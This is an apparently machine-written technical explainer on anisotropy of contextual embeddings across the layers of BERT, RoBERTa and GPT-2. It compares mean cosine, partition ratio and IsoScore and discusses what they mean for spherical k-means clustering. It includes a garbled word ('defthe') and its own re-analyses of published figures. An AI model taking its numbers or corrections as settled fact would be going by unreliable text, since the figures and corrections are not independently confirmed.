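# Anisotropy of contextual embeddings across transformer layers, and what it means for clustering them

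## What are contextual embeddings, and what does it mean for them to be anisotropic?

A contextual embedding is the vector, a list of several hundred numbers, that a language model computes for one occurrence of a word in a text. The vector depends on the surrounding words, so the same word gets a different vector each time it occurs. Researchers cluster these vectors to group the words of a text collection by meaning. In many layers of the best-studied models, though, the vectors of unrelated words point in nearly the same direction. Such a set of vectors is anisotropic, whereas an isotropic set is spread evenly over all directions.

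Thompson and Mimno (2020) argue in *Topic Modeling with Contextualized Word Representation Clusters* that if any two words have near-perfect cosine similarity, clustering will recover only the general word distribution of the corpus, meaning each cluster will hold roughly the same mix of words as the whole collection. Whether that follows depends partly on what "anisotropic" means, and researchers use the word in at least two senses.

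A *token* is one occurrence of a word in running text, and a *word type* is the word as a dictionary entry. The phrase "the dog chased the cat" has five tokens and four word types. Older methods such as word2vec and GloVe assign one vector, called a static embedding, to each word type. All senses of a word then have to share a vector, so "die" the verb has the same vector as "die" the game piece and, in mixed-language text, "die" the German article. A contextual model gives each token its own vector. For 1,000 Wikipedia articles that Thompson and Mimno analysed, this means about 1.2 million vectors, compared with 22,000 from a static method.

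### How a transformer produces the vectors

BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 are transformers, neural networks built as a stack of layers of the same design. Most of the geometric studies use versions with 12 layers and vectors of 768 coordinates.

The software cuts the text into pieces called tokens. It keeps common words whole and splits rare ones. BERT splits "disillusioned" into four tokens, and GPT-2 and RoBERTa split it into two. The model looks up a stored vector for each token and adds information about its position in the text. These layer 0 vectors contain no information about neighbouring words. Each later layer updates every vector in two steps. Attention adds a weighted mixture of information from other positions, and then a small network processes each position's vector separately. Both steps add their result to the incoming vector, so a token's vector changes gradually from layer to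 layer. After layer 12, the model uses the final vectors to predict words.

A text of 100 pieces therefore yields 13 sets of 100 vectors, and anyone clustering them has to choose a layer. When the software splits a word into several pieces, Thompson and Mimno average the pieces' vectors to get one vector for the word.

The three models differ in their training. Google trained BERT (2018) to predict hidden tokens, about 15% of the text, from the words on both sides, and to judge whether one passage followed another in the original. Facebook's RoBERTa (2019) keeps BERT's architecture and hidden-token task, drops the passage task, and was trained on far more text. OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) predicts the next token, and each position can draw only on itself and the tokens to its left. In "the bank of the river", GPT-2's vector for "bank" cannot depend on "river", while BERT's and RoBERTa's can.

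All three models are old now, but they matter here because the claim about clustering concerns them and researchers have measured them layer by layer.

### Clustering tokens by direction

The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(x, y) = \frac{x \cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Length drops out.

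The standard clustering algorithm, k-means, starts with a chosen number *k* of provisional centres. It assigns each vector to the nearest centre by straight-line distance, moves each centre to the average of its assigned vectors, and repeats both steps until the assignments stop changing. Dhillon and Modha's *Concept Decompositions for Large Sparse Text Data using Clustering* studied spherical k-means for text documents. This version assigns each vector to the centre with which it has the highest cosine similarity, and rescales each new average to length 1. The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is $2 - 2\cos$, so if all vectors and centres have length 1, the nearest centre is also the one with the highest cosine. Thompson and Mimno used the spherical version, which is why cosine similarity is central to their argument.

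Clustering needs no labels, so researchers can start from the clusters even if they don't know in advance which concepts a collection contains. One use is finding themes. Topic models such as latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a long-standing statistical method, assign every token in a collection to one of *k* topics, and clustering token vectors likewise assigns each token to one of *k* clusters. Another use is separating word senses. In Thompson and Mimno's BERT clusters, "metal" appeared in one cluster with electrons and ions and in another with jazz and punk. *A Cluster-based Approach for Improving Isotropy in Contextual Embedding Space* (Rajaee and Pilehvar, 2021) reviews earlier work that also found separate regions for parts of speech and for kinds of entity, such as nationalities and dates.

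### Three measures of anisotropy

The commonest measure is the mean cosine, the average cosine similarity of randomly chosen pairs of tokens from one layer:

$$\text{mean cosine} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \cos(x_i, y_i)$$

Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, made the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of randomly chosen words a standard measure of anisotropy for contextual models, and reported values close to 1 in the last layer of GPT-2. He describes vectors with a high average similarity as lying in a narrow cone, because they all point from the origin in similar directions.

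How high a mean cosine must be to indicate anisotropy depends on the number of dimensions. Cosines between random directions get closer to zero as the number of dimensions *d* grows, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{d}$. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) therefore compares the average cosines of real models with the range that isotropic data produce. In 16 dimensions, about one random pair in twenty has a cosine above 0.4, but in 768 dimensions that threshold falls to 0.06, so a layer with a mean cosine of 0.3 is already far from isotropic.

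Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, used a different measure, for static embeddings. They took it from a theory in which a certain sum, the partition function, should come out nearly the same for every vector *c* of length 1:

$$Z(c) = \sum_{w} \exp\!\big(c \cdot v(w)\big), \qquad I = \frac{\min_{c} Z(c)}{\max_{c} Z(c)}$$

Here $v(w)$ is the vector of word *w*. A ratio of 1 means perfect isotropy, and a ratio near 0 means strong anisotropy. No formula gives the exact minimum and maximum, so in practice researchers estimate them by trying only the eigenvectors of $V^\top V$, where *V* is the matrix with the word vectors as its rows. These eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other and include the directions in which the word vectors spread most and least from the origin.

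In the expansion of the exponential, the first-order term is the same for every *c* only if the vectors sum to zero, and the second-order term is the same only if the cloud of vectors extends equally far along every axis. A low ratio can therefore come from an off-centre cloud, a stretched one, or both. Mu and Viswanath found ratios of 0.7 for word2vec and 0.065 for GloVe. Subtracting the mean vector and removing the two or three dominant directions raised these ratios to 0.95 and 0.6, respectively.

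The third measure, IsoScore, comes from Rudman, Gillman and colleagues (2021), in *IsoScore*. They start from the textbook definition, under which a distribution is isotropic when its variance is the same in every direction. Their procedure turns the axes of the cloud to its principal components, takes the variance along each, rescales that list of variances and measures how far it lies from a list of equal values. Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*, reduced a close variant to one line, and the same algebra works for the original. With variances $\lambda_1, \dots, \lambda_d$ along the principal axes,

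$$\text{IsoScore} = \frac{\dfrac{(\sum_i \lambda_i)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2} - 1}{d - 1}$$

The fraction in the numerator works as a count of the dimensions in use. If *k* variances are equal and the rest are zero, it equals *k*. A cloud that fills five of nine dimensions evenly scores (5 − 1)/(9 − 1) = 0.5. The score is very sensitive to a single dominant direction. If 768 directions all have variance 1, raising one of them to 100 lowers IsoScore from 1 to 0.09.

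IsoScore does not depend on the mean of the embeddings, because adding the same vector to every embedding leaves their variances unchanged.

### What the mean cosine measures

The mean cosine, by contrast, depends on almost nothing except a shared direction. Rescale every vector to length 1 and call the results *u* and *v*. The cosine of a pair is then the dot product $u \cdot v$. If the two tokens are independent draws from the same layer, the average of each product of coordinates is the product of the averages:

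$$\mathbb{E}[\cos(x,y)] = \sum_j \mathbb{E}[u_j]\,\mathbb{E}[v_j] = \big\|\mathbb{E}[u]\big\|^2$$

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) applies the same step to each coordinate to show that normally distributed random vectors centred on the origin have an expected cosine similarity of zero.

So the mean cosine is the squared length of the average unit vector. A value of 0.81 means that the average unit vector has length 0.9, which is possible only if nearly all the vectors point in roughly the same direction. The mean cosine reflects a common offset, the mean vector that all tokens in a layer share. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) measures this offset by dividing its length by the mean length of the vectors. If all vectors have the same length, the square of this ratio is the mean cosine. Mu and Viswanath found that static embeddings also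 have an offset, between a sixth and a half of the average vector length, which corresponds to mean cosines of roughly 0.03 to 0.25.

Mean cosine and IsoScore can give conflicting results even for four points in a plane. The points (10, 1), (10, −1), (11, 0) and (9, 0) form a small round cloud centred on (10, 0). The variance is 0.5 in both the horizontal and vertical directions, so IsoScore is 1. However, all four points lie within six degrees of the horizontal axis when viewed from the origin. Their average unit vector has length 0.9975, and the mean cosine is 0.995. Subtracting the centre reduces the mean cosine to 0 and leaves IsoScore at 1. The table adds a stretched cloud, with points at (10, 0), (−10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1).

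| Cloud | Mean cosine | Partition ratio | IsoScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round, centred on (10, 0) | 0.995 | 0.00005 | 1 |
| Round, centred on the origin | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Stretched, centred on the origin | 0 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

The stretched cloud is perfectly isotropic by mean cosine but almost a line by IsoScore. The partition ratio is low for both the off-centre cloud and the stretched one, so it can't be used to distinguish them. It also depends on scale, because vector lengths enter its formula through an exponential. Doubling every coordinate of the off-centre cloud lowers its ratio from 0.00005 to 0.000000002 without changing any angles. This helps explain some of the very small ratios in the literature, such as the $5 \times 10^{-174}$ that Rajaee and Pilehvar report for GPT-2.

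A similar stretched cloud occurs in a real model. When Rajaee and Pilehvar divided GPT-2's vectors into clusters and subtracted each cluster's mean, the points lay along a horizontal line. Random pairs had a cosine near zero, even though the points were spread very unevenly.

A low mean cosine after centring is therefore weak evidence of anything. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if *K* centred vectors have equal lengths, the mean cosine over distinct pairs is exactly −1/(*K* − 1), however the vectors are arranged. (The round cloud at the origin gives −1/3 when we exclude each point's pairing with itself.) The same researchers withdrew a reading of their own earlier data for this reason.

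Data with zero mean can still have a nonzero mean cosine when the vectors vary in length, although Rudman and Eickhoff (2023) state in *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* that it is zero for any such data. For example, the one-dimensional vectors −3, 1, 1 and 1 average to zero, but three point one way and one points the other, so the average unit vector is 0.5 and the mean cosine is 0.25. Centring removes the average of the vectors, while the mean cosine depends on the average of their directions. These two averages are usually close, but they can differ when the data are lopsided.

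### How the older measures fared in tests

Rudman and colleagues derived six requirements from the variance definition and used artificial data to check five measures against them. IsoScore met all six, the partition ratio met two, and the mean cosine met one.

The most telling test shifts a cloud of points without changing its shape. It draws points from a ten-dimensional normal distribution with equal variances and moves the mean of every coordinate from 0 up to 20. IsoScore stays at 1 throughout, while the mean cosine climbs towards 1 and the partition ratio also changes. Another test keeps the mean at zero and raises a single variance, which should make an isotropy score fall steadily towards zero. The partition ratio does so, but the mean cosine does not change. The mean cosine also stays the same when the number of dimensions that the cloud fills is varied. The last test mixes points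 from a round ball with points from a line, a shape named the "skewered meatball", and requires a score of one half when the two groups are equal in number. The partition ratio is stable in this test, but the mean cosine is not.

Two of the failures that Rudman and colleagues report look doubtful. They mark the mean cosine as failing when the variances of a zero-mean cloud all grow by the same factor, but this multiplies every vector by the same constant, which leaves every cosine unchanged. They also report that rotating a two-dimensional cloud moved the partition ratio from 0.45 to 0.67. In exact arithmetic, rotation cannot change the ratio, because the eigenvectors rotate with the points. For this cloud, the ratio is $e^{-0.8}$, or 0.45, at any angle. Reading the rows of the eigenvector matrix instead of its columns gives $e^{-0.4}$, or 0.67, so the likely cause is a coding error.

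Neither point makes the mean cosine a valid measure of how evenly variance is spread. But the requirements and IsoScore are both based on a definition of isotropy as even variance, so a measure of the common offset was bound to fail them. The tests don't show that the offset is unimportant, especially for an algorithm that compares cosines.

On real text, Rudman and colleagues found IsoScores below 0.18 for BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller copy of BERT), GPT and GPT-2, so the models are strongly anisotropic by this measure too. The mean cosines they measured were lower than in earlier studies. They attribute the difference to sampling noise, since they used 250,000 pairs and others used as few as 1,000. That seems unlikely, because a cosine lies between −1 and 1, so the average over 1,000 independent pairs has a standard error of at most about 0.03. Differences in the texts or in the choice of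 tokens seem likelier.

Rudman and Eickhoff showed that IsoScore comes out too low unless the points far outnumber the dimensions. They proposed a corrected version, IsoScore\*, which stabilizes the variance estimates using data from a larger sample. The correction hardly matters for a million tokens in 768 dimensions, but it matters a good deal for the few hundred occurrences of a single word. The score also reflects only how uneven the variances are, not which directions they belong to, as Bernas and colleagues point out. A high score is not obviously desirable for clustering either, since well-separated groups themselves make the variance uneven.

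The two older measures tend to move together on actual embeddings. In *Is Anisotropy Truly Harmful?*, Ait-Saada and Nadif (2023) computed both for 80 combinations of model, choice of layers, dataset and transformation. The correlation was 0.96 when they computed both measures on the dataset being clustered, and 0.76 when they used an outside sample of words. This correlation reveals little about the variance, because a large common offset moves both measures in the same direction.

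The double meaning persists in current work. *The Shape of Learning* (2023) defines anisotropy as the share of the centred variance that lies along the single strongest direction, and Parupudi (2026), in *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings*, also uses the term to mean concentrated variance. *The Geometry of Low-Resource Language Representations* (2026) reports both mean cosine and IsoScore, which is safer. The distinction also matters for clustering. A common offset cancels when one vector is subtracted from another, so it has no effect on the distances in ordinary k-means, but it does affect the cosines that spherical k-means relies on entirely.

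## How does anisotropy differ between the layers of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2?

The 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 have 39 layers in total, counting the input layers. Only GPT-2's last layer comes close to the near-perfect similarity on which Thompson and Mimno base their argument. In the fullest set of estimates, the other 38 layers have mean cosines between 0.07 and 0.75.

### Ethayarajh's comparison of words across contexts

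Ethayarajh studied how strongly a word's vector depends on the surrounding text in BERT, GPT-2 and ELMo, an older model with two recurrent layers. His sentences came from the Semantic Textual Similarity (STS) tasks of 2012 to 2016, in which the same words appear in different sentences. For example, "dog" appears in one sentence about a dog running on the road and in another about a dog trying to get some bacon. He excluded words with fewer than five distinct contexts and estimated his measures from 1,000 randomly sampled word vectors.

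His first measure, self-similarity, is the average cosine between different occurrences of one word. For a word *w* whose *n* occurrences have the vectors $x_1, \dots, x_n$ in some layer,

$$\text{SelfSim}(w) = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{j}\sum_{k \neq j}\cos(x_j, x_k)$$

It equals 1 if context has no effect on the vectors. The second measure, intra-sentence similarity, compares each word of a sentence *s* with the average $\bar{x}$ of the sentence's word vectors:

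$$\text{IntraSim}(s) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\cos(x_i, \bar{x})$$

Neither measure can be interpreted by itself in an anisotropic layer. A self-similarity of 0.95 means that a word's vectors hardly change with context if random words have an average cosine of 0, but if that average is 0.99, the word's occurrences are less alike than random words are. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted the layer's average cosine between random words from both measures. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, he specifies that the random pairs consist of different words.

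The mean cosine similarity was above zero in every layer except ELMo's input layer. In GPT-2 it was roughly 0.6 in layers 2 to 8, then rose more and more steeply to almost 1 in layer 12. In BERT it also tended to rise with depth, although layer 11 was much more anisotropic than layer 12.

Corrected self-similarity fell with depth in all three models, and in GPT-2's last layer it was close to zero. Words such as "the", "of" and "to" had some of the lowest values. They have few distinct senses, so Ethayarajh concluded that the variety of a word's contexts affects its self-similarity more than the number of its meanings does.

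Corrected intra-sentence similarity rose with depth in ELMo, fell with depth but stayed above zero in BERT, and was about zero in most layers of GPT-2.

In *Low Anisotropy Sense Retrofitting (LASeR)*, Bihani and Rayz (2021) applied the same correction to occurrences of a word in a single sense, using text annotated with word senses. In BERT, the corrected similarity fell from 0.82 at layer 0 to 0.20 at layer 11, then rose slightly to 0.24. In GPT-2, it never exceeded 0.12 and was 0.00 at layer 12. But it was already 0.08 at layer 0, where the vectors contain no context, so context can't fully explain GPT-2's low values.

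### Problems with the corrected measures

When the mean cosine between random words is high, subtracting it limits corrected self-similarity to a small value. If random words average 0.99, the corrected score can't exceed 0.01. Suppose the occurrences of one word average 0.999. They then lie about 2.6 degrees apart, while random words lie about 8 degrees apart, so the word's vectors form a tight group even though its corrected score is only 0.009. A score near zero in GPT-2's last layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer's vectors no longer group by word.

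The correction for sentences has a different flaw. The baseline is the average cosine between two words, but the measure compares each word with an average that includes the word itself. For *n* vectors of equal length, with the same cosine *c* between every pair, the measure comes to

$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + (n-1)\,c}{n}}$$

Ten mutually perpendicular word vectors would have an intra-sentence similarity of 0.32, even though they are unrelated. If the mean cosine between words, *c*, is 0.4, a typical value for BERT's upper layers, subtracting it leaves a corrected score of 0.28. If *c* is 0.9, the corrected score is 0.05. Ethayarajh reports corrected scores above 0.20 for all but one layer of BERT and ELMo, which is about what unrelated words would produce. The decline in the corrected score in BERT's upper layers may also partly reflect the rising mean cosine.

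GPT-2's scores near zero need another explanation, because *c* = 0.6 would give a score of 0.20. Unequal vector lengths could explain them. If one vector in a ten-word sentence is far longer than the rest, the sentence average points in almost the same direction as that vector, and the corrected score drops to 0.04.

Ethayarajh's best-known figure is that a static embedding can explain less than 5% of the variance in a word's contextual vectors. He defthe share as the largest squared singular value of the matrix of a word's vectors, divided by the sum of all the squared singular values. For vectors of equal length, this ratio can't be smaller than the word's self-similarity. ELMo's input layer gives every occurrence of a word the same vector, so its ratio must be 100%, yet he reports uncorrected averages below 5% for all layers of ELMo and BERT. The figures would make sense if the software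 subtracted each word's mean vector first. In that case they measure how a word's vectors scatter around their mean, and don't show that the mean represents them poorly.

His own benchmark results suggest that one vector per word can work quite well. He used the first principal component of each word's vectors as its static embedding and ran nine standard tests of word meaning on these embeddings. Those from BERT's layer 1 beat GloVe on seven of the nine tests, while those from GPT-2's layer 12 beat it on one.

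### Mean cosines for every layer

Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, estimated anisotropy at every layer of the three models. They gave each model about 85,000 tokens from random English Wikipedia articles, in stretches of 128 tokens, and averaged the cosine similarity of 500,000 random pairs of token embeddings.

| Layer | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.484 | 0.066 | 0.143 |
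| 1 | 0.626 | 0.154 | 0.442 |
| 2 | 0.612 | 0.224 | 0.627 |
| 3 | 0.589 | 0.234 | 0.659 |
| 4 | 0.549 | 0.283 | 0.666 |
| 5 | 0.517 | 0.360 | 0.672 |
| 6 | 0.485 | 0.382 | 0.679 |
| 7 | 0.466 | 0.342 | 0.705 |
| 8 | 0.461 | 0.326 | 0.690 |
| 9 | 0.466 | 0.380 | 0.675 |
| 10 | 0.498 | 0.396 | 0.689 |
| 11 | 0.640 | 0.506 | 0.696 |
| 12 | 0.885 | 0.370 | 0.745 |

GPT-2's input vectors are already far from isotropic. The mean cosine between random tokens rises at layer 1, falls slowly until layer 8, and then jumps from 0.50 to 0.885 over the last two layers. Even 0.885 corresponds to an angle of about 28 degrees, so the vectors of two random tokens point in similar but not nearly identical directions.

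In Timkey and van Schijndel's measurements, BERT's embeddings start close to isotropic and their anisotropy rises slowly, with a dip around layers 7 and 8. It peaks at layer 11 and falls at layer 12, as Ethayarajh also found. But Bihani and Rayz report a steady rise through all of BERT's layers. The results may differ because Bihani and Rayz used only nouns, verbs and adjectives with several senses, while Timkey and van Schijndel sampled every kind of token, including punctuation.

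RoBERTa's mean cosine triples at layer 1, passes 0.6 at layer 2 and then stays between 0.63 and 0.75. Moving a few layers down from the top would therefore hardly reduce the common offset, whereas in GPT-2, moving from layer 12 to layer 10 nearly halves the mean cosine.

Bihani and Rayz found more anisotropy in GPT-2 and XLNet than in BERT and ELECTRA, and suggested that the difference comes from learning from context on one side only. The RoBERTa column is also evidence against this explanation, because RoBERTa learns from both sides, as BERT does, yet its mean cosine is higher than GPT-2's in every layer from 2 to 11.

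In the most anisotropic layers of all three models, a few coordinates contribute most of the mean cosine similarity, so these curves partly reflect changes in those few coordinates.

### GPT-2's layer 12 includes an extra step

GPT-2's last layer also differs from the others in how the software computes it. Timkey and van Schijndel took their models from Hugging Face's transformers library. The library's *Source code for transformers.modeling_gpt2* shows that the program saves the vectors just before each of the 12 blocks, as layers 0 to 11. After the last block, it applies a final layer normalisation and saves only the result, as layer 12. An older release of the file does the same.

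Layer normalisation works on one token's vector at a time:

$$\text{LN}(x)_j = \gamma_j\,\frac{x_j - m}{s} + \beta_j$$

Here *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the vector's own 768 coordinates. The model learns the gains $\gamma_j$ and biases $\beta_j$ in training and uses the same values for every token. Dividing by *s* only changes a vector's length, but the other operations can change the angles between tokens. The gains stretch some coordinates more than others, and the biases add a common offset to every token. Suppose two token vectors are perpendicular and have length 1 before the model adds the biases. If the bias vector has length 2 and is perpendicular to both, adding it raises the cosine between the two token vectors from 0 to 0.8.

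Inside each GPT-2 block, attention and the feed-forward network take a normalised copy of the vector as input, and the block adds their results to the unnormalised original. The vectors from layers 1 to 11 are therefore running sums, but the layer 12 sum is also normalised. BERT and RoBERTa normalise at the end of every layer, so their layer 11 and layer 12 vectors are both normalised.

The rise in GPT-2's mean cosine from 0.640 at layer 11 to 0.885 at layer 12 therefore combines the effects of the last block and the final normalisation, and the published estimates don't separate them. The normalisation can't explain the whole late rise, because the mean cosine already increases from 0.498 to 0.640 between layers 10 and 11, but it could still account for a large share of the last step. At layer 11, three coordinates each contribute about 27% of the mean cosine, while at layer 12 a single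 coordinate contributes 76%.

In clustering work, "the last layer of GPT-2" can therefore refer to two different sets of vectors. The output of block 12 before the normalisation may have a different geometry from the layer 12 that the library returns.

### Why the estimates for GPT-2 differ

Both studies put GPT-2's anisotropy at about 0.6 in layer 2, but their values differ in later layers. At layer 8, Ethayarajh's value is still about 0.6, while Timkey and van Schijndel's is 0.461. At layer 12, he found almost perfect similarity and they found 0.885. Sampling noise is too small to explain these gaps, even with only 1,000 vectors.

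The software may contribute to the gap at layer 12. Ethayarajh used an earlier version of the library, so his vectors may come from before the final normalisation. This difference can't affect layer 8, where the texts and the choice of tokens are more likely causes of the gap.

Ethayarajh used single sentences, while Timkey and van Schijndel used 128-token stretches. Tokens from short sentences share a small set of early positions, which could make their vectors more alike.

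Short inputs also contain a larger share of first tokens. About 16% of random token pairs include a first token when the inputs are 12-token sentences, compared with fewer than 2% when inputs are 128 tokens long. Timkey and van Schijndel found that in layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2 and RoBERTa, first tokens have a mean cosine similarity above 0.99 with each other, whatever the words are. Whether a larger share of first tokens raises or lowers the overall average depends on their cosine similarity with other tokens, which neither study reports.

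The way the two studies chose pairs probably matters less. Timkey and van Schijndel allowed both members of a pair to be the same word, but only about one in a hundred random pairs in English is like this. These pairs could raise the average by about 0.01 at most, and Timkey and van Schijndel's values are already lower than Ethayarajh's. Ethayarajh excluded words with fewer than five contexts, which could have a larger effect, since the embeddings of rare words may point in different directions from those of common ones.

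The choice of sample alone may change the estimates considerably. Timkey and van Schijndel also report a mean cosine similarity of 0.623 for GPT-2 tokens outside first position in layers 2 to 11, while their layer-by-layer estimates average 0.53 over the same layers. Excluding first tokens can't explain the difference, because it removes fewer than 2% of the pairs and could raise the average by no more than about 0.025. If the 0.623 figure comes from a different sample of text, then changing the sample moved the estimate by nearly 0.1, more than half of the gap with Ethayarajh at layer 8.

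The studies differ in corpus, input length and word selection, so we can't tell from their results which matters most. A published mean cosine is best treated as a rough guide, accurate to perhaps 0.1 or 0.15, and the value is easy to measure on the texts one wants to cluster.

### The partition ratio gives different curves

Rajaee and Pilehvar measured the partition ratio in every layer, using the development set of the STS Benchmark. A ratio of 1 means perfect isotropy. The table gives about half of their values.

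| Layer | GPT-2 | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.5 \times 10^{-2}$ | $4.6 \times 10^{-4}$ | $9.1 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 1 | $9.9 \times 10^{-24}$ | $9.9 \times 10^{-6}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| 4 | $1.6 \times 10^{-27}$ | $9.2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $5.4 \times 10^{-12}$ |
| 7 | $1.3 \times 10^{-37}$ | $1.1 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 9 | $6.4 \times 10^{-55}$ | $2.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $1.3 \times 10^{-10}$ |
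| 11 | $1.8 \times 10^{-132}$ | $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$ | $1.4 \times 10^{-10}$ |
| 12 | $5.0 \times 10^{-174}$ | $5.0 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2.7 \times 10^{-6}$ |

The partition ratios partly agree with the mean cosines. BERT is less isotropic at layer 11 than at layer 12, and more isotropic than RoBERTa in almost every layer. But GPT-2 becomes steadily less isotropic by the partition ratio from layer 2 to layer 9, while its mean cosine falls over the same layers. Its partition ratio at layer 10, $4.1 \times 10^{-32}$, is far from those of the neighbouring layers and may be a misprint. RoBERTa's layer 12 has the highest mean cosine in that model, yet by the partition ratio it is the most isotropic layer after the input.

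The two measures also rank the input layers differently. GPT-2's is the most isotropic of the three by the partition ratio but clearly the least isotropic by mean cosine, at 0.484 against 0.066 for BERT. Rajaee and Pilehvar noticed that their result contradicted Ethayarajh's and suggested that the choice of measure was the cause. That seems right, since both studies used sentences from the STS tasks.

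The partition ratio's sensitivity to vector length probably explains much of the disagreement. If the longest vector in a layer has length *R*, every exponential in the partition sum lies between $e^{-R}$ and $e^{R}$, so the ratio can't be smaller than $e^{-2R}$. For vectors of length 1, this minimum is 0.135, however tightly they bunch together. GPT-2's ratio at layer 12 is about $e^{-399}$, which is possible only if the longest vector there is at least about 200 units long.

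Each GPT-2 block adds its output to an unnormalised vector, so the vectors can get longer from layer to layer, which would lower the ratio. RoBERTa's ratio could recover at layer 12 if the vectors there are shorter. Spherical k-means ignores length, so the mean cosines are more relevant to it than the ratio.

A layer can have a relatively low mean cosine and still vary mostly along a few directions. Bihani and Rayz calculated how much of each layer's variance lies along its ten strongest directions. These account for 17 to 24% of the variance in BERT, but up to 97% in GPT-2. Most of GPT-2's share lies along a single direction, especially in layers 3 to 8, and its mean cosine is lowest around layer 8. GPT-2's middle layers therefore have a smaller common offset than its last layer, but the variation between their token embeddings is almost one-dimensional.

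## Which coordinates make the vectors look alike?

In nearly every layer of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2, a few of the 768 coordinates produce most of the mean cosine similarity between token vectors. Timkey and van Schijndel call them rogue dimensions. Some are large for almost every token, which raises all the cosines together. Others vary widely between tokens, so they determine which tokens look alike. The variable ones are worse for clustering, because clusters depend on which tokens are most similar, not on how high the cosines are overall.

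### Splitting cosine similarity by coordinate

The dot product is a sum over coordinates, so cosine similarity is also a sum with one term per coordinate:

$$\cos(x, y) = \sum_{i=1}^{768} \frac{x_i\,y_i}{\|x\|\,\|y\|}$$

Timkey and van Schijndel averaged each coordinate's term over their random pairs of tokens and divided by the layer's mean cosine. This gives each coordinate's share of the mean cosine. If all coordinates contributed equally, each share would be 0.13%.

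| Layer | Mean cosine | Largest share | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 0 | 0.484 | 5.4% | 5.1% | 5.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 8 | 0.461 | 37.6% | 15.6% | 14.1% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76.3% | 13.1% | 7.8% |
| BERT, layer 0 | 0.066 | 15.9% | 7.6% | 3.5% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88.4% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.370 | 68.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 0 | 0.143 | 72.6% | 4.0% | 2.1% |
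| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.745 | 66.3% | 26.2% | 2.0% |

BERT has one dominant coordinate, RoBERTa has two, and GPT-2 has about three.

The shares also show how large a coordinate typically is. For independent tokens, a coordinate's average contribution to cosine similarity is the square of its mean value in vectors rescaled to length 1. GPT-2's top coordinate in layer 12 contributes 0.763 × 0.885, or 0.675, so its mean in the rescaled vectors is about 0.82 in size. No coordinate of a length-1 vector can exceed 1, so the coordinate must be large in most tokens, not just a few, to produce this mean.

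Timkey and van Schijndel then removed the five coordinates with the largest contributions and measured again. They report that the mean cosine never exceeds 0.25 in any layer of any model. By their own figures, this can't be true of GPT-2's input layer, where the top five coordinates supply at most 26% of a mean cosine of 0.484. The other coordinates supply at least 0.36, so the common offset in this layer is spread over many coordinates. The result is plausible for the layers that contain context, and Luo, Kulmizev and Mao had already found something similar in *Positional Artefacts Propagate Through Masked Language Model Embeddings* (2020). When they set one coordinate of BERT and two of RoBERTa to zero, the vectors became close to isotropic.

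Removing the five coordinates also changes Ethayarajh's result for GPT-2's last layer, where occurrences of one word looked hardly more alike than random words. Without those coordinates, occurrences of the same word are consistently more alike than random words in every layer of every model. So GPT-2's last layer does preserve word identity, but a few coordinates obscure it when similarity is measured by cosine.

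### Constant coordinates and variable ones

Suppose each token's vector consists of one rogue coordinate, always equal to 3, and a remainder *z* of length 1 that contains everything else. The cosine between two tokens is then

$$\cos = \frac{9 + z \cdot z'}{10}$$

Two token vectors have a cosine of 0.9 if their remainders (the vectors without the rogue coordinate) are perpendicular, and 0.95 if their remainders have a cosine of 0.5. Every cosine lies between 0.8 and 1, but removing the rogue coordinate would not change the ranking of pairs by similarity.

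Now let the coordinate be 3 for half of the tokens and −3 for the other half. Two tokens with the same sign have a cosine of at least 0.8, and two with opposite signs have a cosine of at most −0.8, whatever their remainders. A single coordinate almost completely determines which pairs look alike, even though the mean cosine is close to zero.

A constant coordinate preserves the similarity ranking exactly only if the vectors have equal lengths once that coordinate is removed. Otherwise, tokens with short remainders lie closer to the shared axis and look more alike than they should.

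To find out which coordinates affect the ranking, Timkey and van Schijndel calculated the cosines of the same pairs with and without the top coordinates and squared the correlation between the two sets. An *r*² near 1 means the removed coordinates made little difference to which pairs looked similar, while an *r*² near 0 means they largely determined which pairs did. They repeated the test with straight-line distance, removing the coordinates with the highest variance.

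| Layer | Cosine, one removed | Cosine, three removed | Distance, one removed | Distance, three removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 3 | 0.991 | 0.849 | 0.992 | 0.257 |
| GPT-2, layer 9 | 0.921 | 0.490 | 0.990 | 0.002 |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.819 | 0.232 | 0.909 | 0.333 |
| BERT, layer 2 | 0.580 | 0.568 | 0.993 | 0.992 |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.046 | 0.048 | 0.434 | 0.433 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.213 | 0.214 | 0.990 | 0.989 |

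For RoBERTa's layer 12, the cosine figure is 0.566 after removing one coordinate and 0.301 after removing three. The published distance figures for RoBERTa are identical to its cosine figures, which is almost certainly a copying error. For every transformer, the figures for removing three coordinates also match those for removing five, so the columns for three may really be for five.

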